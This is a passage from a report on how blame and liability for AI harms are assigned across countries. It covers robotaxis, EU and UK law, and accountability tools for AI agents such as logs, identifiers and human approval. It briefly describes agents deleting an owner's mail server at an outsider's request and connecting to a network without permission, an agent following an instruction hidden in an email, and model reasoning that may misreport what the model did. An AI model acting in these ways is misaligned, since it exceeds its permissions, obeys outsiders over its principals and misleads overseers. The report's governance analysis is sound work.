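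The change would not help if the 10 points went to the victim, because she would then be owed only $90,000, or nothing in a state with contributory negligence. It could also be harsh on defendants. In the paper's example of the existing doctrine, a defendant with 1 per cent of the fault might have to pay $99,000 of a $100,000 loss because the other defendant has less money.

People also blame users who have no control. None of the six sets of rules would make the robotaxi's passenger liable just for riding in the car, although Chinese and Korean participants gave such passengers some responsibility. The owner of a private driverless car would usually be liable in Germany, Japan and South Korea, which fits the Chinese and Korean participants' view that owners are more responsible than taxi passengers. But the insurer pays most or all of the cost, and the owner can be liable without a court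 finding that they did anything wrong.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deliberately departs from public intuition about blame. Once the relevant part is in force, a person in the driver's seat of an authorised car will not commit an offence because of how the car drives itself. Responsibility for the driving will fall instead on the company behind the authorised system, according to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*. The person loses this protection if the car signals them to take over and they don't do so by the end of a transition period. In the experiment by Beckers and colleagues, by contrast, participants blamed even attentive drivers.

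Liability rules place less responsibility on developers than the public does. Outside California, an insurer or the taxi company usually pays the pedestrian first. The developer pays only if someone later proves a defect, often in a little-publicized dispute between two companies. This suits a victim who needs her medical bills paid, but it may not satisfy a public that wants the developer to answer for the harm, as most Britons in the YouGov poll on security breaches seemed to.

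The EU directive gives victims a direct claim against the developer, but the developer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Such a case resembles Matthias's responsibility gap. Many people might find this exception too generous. In the factory waste study by Zemba and colleagues, American and Japanese students still held executives responsible for a harm of this kind. The directive lets countries remove the exception for particular types of product if they can justify it, so governments that share the students' view have some room to act on it.

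Still, the students rated responsibility and were not asked who should pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites other research by Lima and colleagues in which people assigned responsibility to both developers and users but expected developers to pay more. Lawmakers who want to follow public opinion on compensation need more research on who people think should pay.

### The case for following local intuition

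If people in two countries blame different parties, each country could write its liability rules to match. The main argument for doing so is legitimacy. The legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley argued that people obey the law more readily when it agrees with their sense of justice. They were writing about criminal law, where the argument is stronger because, unlike an insurance payment, a conviction condemns someone. Some evidence suggests that people also react badly to AI liability rules they think unfair. Chinese participants were less willing to buy an automated car after hearing that a driver had received too much of the liability.

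A more practical argument is that juries may bend a rule they dislike. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites a study of real verdicts by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to assign victims more than half the fault in states where such victims receive nothing than in states without a cut-off. But the states may differ in other ways, and the mock jurors in the paper's own experiment rarely put victims above such a cut-off. The argument is also weak outside the United States, because judges decide nearly all civil cases in the other five places.

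Deterrence is the most important reason not to follow intuition. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, but only if it falls on someone who can prevent them. Suppose a better sensor would prevent robotaxi accidents at a cost of $95,000 for each one avoided, and each accident costs $100,000. A developer that pays the full $100,000 saves money by fitting the sensor. If the law follows the intuition that passengers are partly responsible and makes them pay 10 per cent, they still can't make up for a missing sensor, but the developer now pays only $90,000 per accident, which is less than the cost of preventing it.

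In the same example, a passenger with no controls has done nothing that the law would normally call careless, and popular support for the charge does not make it fairer. Basing laws on intuition could also write prejudice into them. In the study by Rachlinski and Wistrich, American judges assigned more fault to a taxi driver called Bonnie than to one called Brad for the same accident.

Deterrence and intuition sometimes agree. People in many of the experiments blamed developers heavily, and developers are often best able to prevent harm. But Roussou and colleagues warn that American juries might treat an unusual failure as a defect even if automated cars are safer overall, which could discourage companies from improving the cars.

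People's intuitions also change faster than laws. Germany's new statute is the first thorough revision of its product liability law since 1989, while Brazilians became much less positive about AI within two years. A rule based on public opinion in 2023, when chatbots were new, might already be out of date.

The same AI agent can be on sale in dozens of countries on the day of its release. If each country divided liability according to local opinion, a developer and its insurer would have to estimate the risk separately for each one. Roussou and colleagues expect differences of this kind to complicate compliance and insurance pricing. The EU has largely standardized liability rules for defective products, although nobody has shown that Finns and Italians, for example, blame software alike. Its directive forbids member states to adopt stricter or more lenient rules than its own, apart from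 a few listed exceptions.

### Whether the measured differences are large enough

The differences between countries seem small compared with the effects of the rules. Koreans gave the person in a driverless car or taxi 0.79 more points of responsibility out of 10 than Chinese participants did. If a court turned that directly into money, the difference would be $7,900 in a $100,000 case. This is about the same as the 8-percentage-point difference between Bonnie and Brad among American judges. Assigning 10% of the fault to a victim costs her $10,000 under comparative negligence and the whole $100,000 under contributory negligence.

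The AI pilot study gives even less support for separate rules, because it found the same pattern in Japan, Germany and the United States. But it was too small to rule out differences that would matter in court. Governments in Africa, South Asia and Latin America also cannot assume that their publics agree with those researchers have studied.

No measured difference justifies a separate rule. To justify one, a difference would have to change which party people think should pay, not just add a few points to a party's rating, and it would have to appear in more than one kind of accident.

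The best-supported difference between countries is that people in Britain, but not in China, blamed a careless blogger more when the blogger had used a chatbot. Even this difference does not require different statutes, because judges in negligence cases already consider how much care a reasonable person would have taken, and they decide that partly by local standards. Under the same general rule, a British court could therefore expect a blogger to check a chatbot's text more carefully than a Chinese court would.

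## Making someone answerable for an AI agent

A court can hold a company or a user to a standard of care only if it can find out what the agent did and who was behind it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which it is not obvious who was responsible. An agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge. The fault might lie with the person who made the request, the agent, or the owner, who had not set up access controls. It might also lie with the developers of the software that gave the agent unrestricted access to the computer, or with the company that trained the underlying model. Shapira and colleagues leave the question open, but at a minimum they want builders and deployers to state what human oversight exists, what it can plausibly achieve and which failures remain.

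### What each measure can establish

Several practical measures can tie an AI agent's action to a person or company. Most supply facts that people need to assign blame under the path model, such as who caused the harm and who could have prevented it.

| Measure | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Named responsible owner | Who had a duty to prevent the harm, and who must now answer for it? |
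| Agent identifier | Which agent acted, and for whom? |
| Activity log | What did the agent do, and did that cause the harm? |
| Recorded instructions and permissions | What did each person intend, and what did they allow? |
| Approval of consequential actions | Could a human have stopped it? |
| Incident report | What did the company know, and what did it do about it? |
| Route to compensation | Who pays, whether or not anyone is to blame? |

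IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, recommends tying each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Naming a department leaves open which person in it has to act. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that every agent must have a designated human owner who is accountable in practice as well as on paper. That owner may have to answer for harm without deserving blame for it, like the careful lorry driver in Kiener's example.

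An identifier has to distinguish between copies of an agent, because copies of the same model can do different things for different people. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an AI app improve a slow internet connection. The app launches seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents, and together they connect to a defence contractor's network without permission. Three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody claims the one that approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues compare the identification they want to the checks banks make on their customers.

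A person harmed by an anonymous AI agent cannot tell whom to sue, even from a complete log of the agent's actions. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that a legal claim must link the action to the agent and the agent to a definite person or company. It adds that the person identified this way may be a front for whoever is really responsible.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging each agent's actions, its messages to other agents and its intermediate results, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. The system should record these events itself instead of relying on the agent's account, since IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain what it did. IMDA also recommends preventing anyone from deleting records of failures.

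Recorded instructions matter because Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the agent much less, and the user much more, when the user had ordered the hacking. Permissions show what a person allowed the agent to do beyond the instruction. An IMDA case study describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. The system blocks anything outside these limits and logs the attempt. If the agent overpaid someone within the limits, an investigator could see that the director had authorised a payment of that size.

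*Who Governs the Machine?* recommends following a fixed procedure after an incident to identify the agent, reconstruct its actions, find the governance failures that contributed and assign accountability to the right person and level of the organisation. The procedure helps victims only if the company also promptly tells them what happened. Philadelphia's police did not hear about the false tip for almost twelve weeks.

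None of these records provides compensation for victims. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and a digital certificate would link each of its official actions to its human owners. Like other forms of AI personhood, it would help victims only if the law also required it to carry insurance or hold a minimum level of assets.

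### An agent sends files to the wrong client

Suppose an accounting firm buys an AI agent from a software company. An employee asks the agent to send Harlow Foods its payroll files, but the agent emails them to Harlow Homes, another client. The software company is the developer, the firm is the deployer and the employee is the user.

The most useful record is the log entry that shows where the agent got the wrong address.

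| Source of the wrong address | Who is probably at fault | What else an investigator should check |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's instruction | User | Whether the agent should have noticed that the files belonged to another client |
| The firm's client database | Deployer | Who entered the address, and whether anyone had reported the error |
| The agent confused two similar names | Developer | Whether the developer had tested for this and warned the firm |
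| An email from an outsider told the agent to use it | The outsider, and perhaps the developer or deployer | Whether the developer had protected the agent against such messages, and whether the firm let it act on them |

Logs that record only an AI agent's actions often don't show when it followed an instruction hidden in an email. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, proposes tracking the origin of both the user's prompts and the other data the agent receives. The firm could then tell a hidden instruction from one given by an employee.

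The address alone isn't enough to assign blame, because more than one party can be at fault. Suppose the agent confused the two Harlows, but the developer had set it to ask for approval before emailing files outside the firm, and the firm had switched this off to save time. The permission record would then show that the firm was partly at fault. If the developer had shipped the agent without any such check, the developer would bear more of the blame.

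A mistake by the agent also doesn't prove that the developer was careless. To show carelessness, Harlow Foods would need the developer's test results and any earlier complaints, which the accounting firm's log would not contain. The new EU rules give some claimants a right to obtain such evidence. A client without that right might end up blaming the accounting firm simply because the firm has better records.

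### Whether a human approver settles responsibility

IMDA recommends that a human approve irreversible actions, including sending communications, so the agent in this example should have asked before emailing the files. Companies may assume that whoever clicks "approve" is then responsible.

People seem ready to hold a human responsible for mistakes made in a team with an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two humans or a human and an AI, and the story did not make clear which member had caused the mistake. Participants held the human 7 to 14 points out of 100 more responsible when the other member was an AI (d from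 0.24 to 0.71), even when they imagined being that human. They saw the AI as less autonomous than a human, which helped to explain the difference.

The human in these stories was a teammate rather than an approver, and the researchers did not register their plans in advance. Still, the results suggest that adding a human to the process gives people someone to blame, even without evidence that the human did anything wrong.

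People who approve an AI agent's actions may feel less responsible for them when they have no alternative to choose. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always showed six possible actions, but an AI system let participants select all six, four, two or only one. Every action in the last emergency led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one. Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

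Participants with a single option felt least responsible, but their design was the safest: they made the best decisions because the system had removed all the wrong options. All participants could reject every option, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might add meaningless choices to make an overseer seem responsible.

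These participants rated themselves, whereas other people blamed the drivers in the study by Beckers and colleagues, even when the drivers had been paying attention. An approver could therefore end up in Elish's moral crumple zone, blamed by the public for a decision they didn't really make. Approval settles responsibility only if the approver has the information, time and authority to refuse. The request "Send payroll files to Harlow?" does not meet this standard, but a request with the full address and a warning that the files belong to a different client might.

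IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who approves everything within two seconds is probably not reading the requests. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, because the agent may make few mistakes. The accounting firm could check whether its reviewers are paying attention by occasionally putting a wrong recipient in a test request and seeing whether anyone notices.

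### Whether explanations and wording redirect blame

In the hiring study by Lima and colleagues, an explanation from the AI raised blame for the humans only when it was sexist. What an explanation reveals therefore seems to matter more than whether the system gives one, though designers sometimes hope that an explanation will direct blame to the right people. Explanations are still worth keeping, because the sexist one exposed a fault that the applicant could not otherwise have seen.

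Another common recommendation is to avoid describing AI as if it were human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such descriptions may conceal the people and institutions that develop, deploy and profit from AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou and colleagues tested whether these descriptions change people's views. Between January and May 2026, they had US residents read seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by how responsible each was for harm in a set of short stories. After the researchers excluded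 people who did badly on a reading test, 815 participants remained, including 97 who had read articles about catastrophic risks from AI instead.

The human-like language made no clear difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypotheses of an effect and of no effect. With both technologies combined, the data favoured no effect on the ranking of any of the three parties. For language models alone, the data favoured no effect on the developer's ranking but were inconclusive about the user and the AI.

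The articles about catastrophic risks were meant to check that reading could change people's views at all. They made participants more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but did not noticeably change how participants ranked the user or the developer. It is therefore unclear whether any reading material would have changed those rankings. Participants could also have come to blame a party more or less strongly without changing its rank.

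Participants read general articles about AI and then judged separate stories, and the experiment did not vary how those stories described the AI. It therefore gives little reason to expect that changing the language of brochures or news articles will change whom people blame, but it did not test what happens when a company writes "the agent decided to send the files" in its own incident report. When Joo made the AI in the story more humanlike, participants who rated each party separately did not blame the humans any less. If an agent sent the files because the company's approval setting was off, the company should still tell the client that, because it explains what went wrong.

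### Accountability and moving blame

A measure improves accountability if it helps people find out who was at fault, prevent the next failure or compensate the victim. A measure that does none of these but makes someone else look responsible only moves blame. Some measures can do either, depending on how a company uses them.

| Measure | Improves accountability if | Only moves blame if |
|---|---|---|
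| Named owner | The owner can stop the agent and change its permissions | The owner is a junior employee with no such power |
| Human approval | The reviewer can spot errors and refuse | The reviewer has one realistic option or no time |
| Activity log | It also covers the company's settings and changes to the agent | It records only what the user did |
| Warning to users | Users can check the agent's work before it takes effect | The agent acts before they see anything |
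| Contract between companies | It gives each duty to the company that can carry it out | It makes a small deployer answer for defects it cannot detect |

IMDA advises organisations to tell users what they are responsible for, such as double-checking the information an agent provides. This is reasonable when an agent drafts a report that the user can check, but if an agent emails files without showing them to anyone, the warning would protect only the company.

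Clearing a company of blame can also be the right result. If the log shows that the employee typed the wrong address, the developer probably deserves to be cleared. But the log should be just as usable as evidence against the developer, which is a good reason for the deployer or an independent party to hold a copy.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends assigning accountability to particular roles in advance, so that someone is accountable even if the cause of the harm remains unclear. Harlow Foods would then know whom to contact on the first day. But the person in that role should not automatically take the blame, since they may not be at fault.

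### What to keep the same and what to adapt

Identifiers, logs, records of permissions and the power to stop an agent should work the same way everywhere. They establish facts, such as where the wrong address came from, that are the same whether the client is in Seoul or Berlin. An agent may also act in several countries during one task, so a gap in one country's records could leave the whole sequence unexplained. Prompt notice to the people affected and a route to compensation should be universal too, although the law will determine who pays.

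Agent identifiers and logs are still at an early stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too soon to know whether they would prove effective or practical at scale. NIST's concept paper, which drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*), proposes a project that would start with agents inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, which are the hardest to trace.

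Countries may reasonably differ over who can identify an agent's owner. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that China announced national standards in June 2026 that include a unified identity system for agents. He et al. describe a Chinese national system, scheduled to launch in the third quarter of 2026, that hides the owner from every business the agent deals with. The police ministry holds the owner's identity, and a second agency holds the link between the agent and a pseudonym. To identify the owner, a legal authority must compel both. He et al. acknowledge that a state able to compel both agencies can always identify the owner, and argue that the right design depends on whether people in a country have more to fear from companies or from the state. Where businesses cannot see the owner, a victim would depend more on a complaint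 channel that can pass a claim on to the owner.

IMDA recommends giving users a human contact for when an agent malfunctions. That contact could be a phone line in one country and a messaging app or an ombudsman in another. Complaint forms also need to be adapted, not just translated. In Japanese, asking who bears *sekinin* can mean asking who was at fault or who should put things right, so a form should ask the two questions separately.

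Companies have less reason to write a different apology for each country. In a study that measured trust rather than blame, both Americans and Koreans generally responded better to a robot that accepted fault than to one that denied it. There is somewhat more support for varying who apologises, because Japanese students held a new school principal more responsible than American students did for an incident before the principal's time. A Japanese client might therefore expect the head of the accounting firm to apologise, while an American client might be satisfied with an apology from the manager who runs the agent. Nobody seems to have tested this for harm caused by AI agents. A company could do so by sending clients in each country the same account of an incident under different signatures, then asking whom they blame and whether they want anything more.
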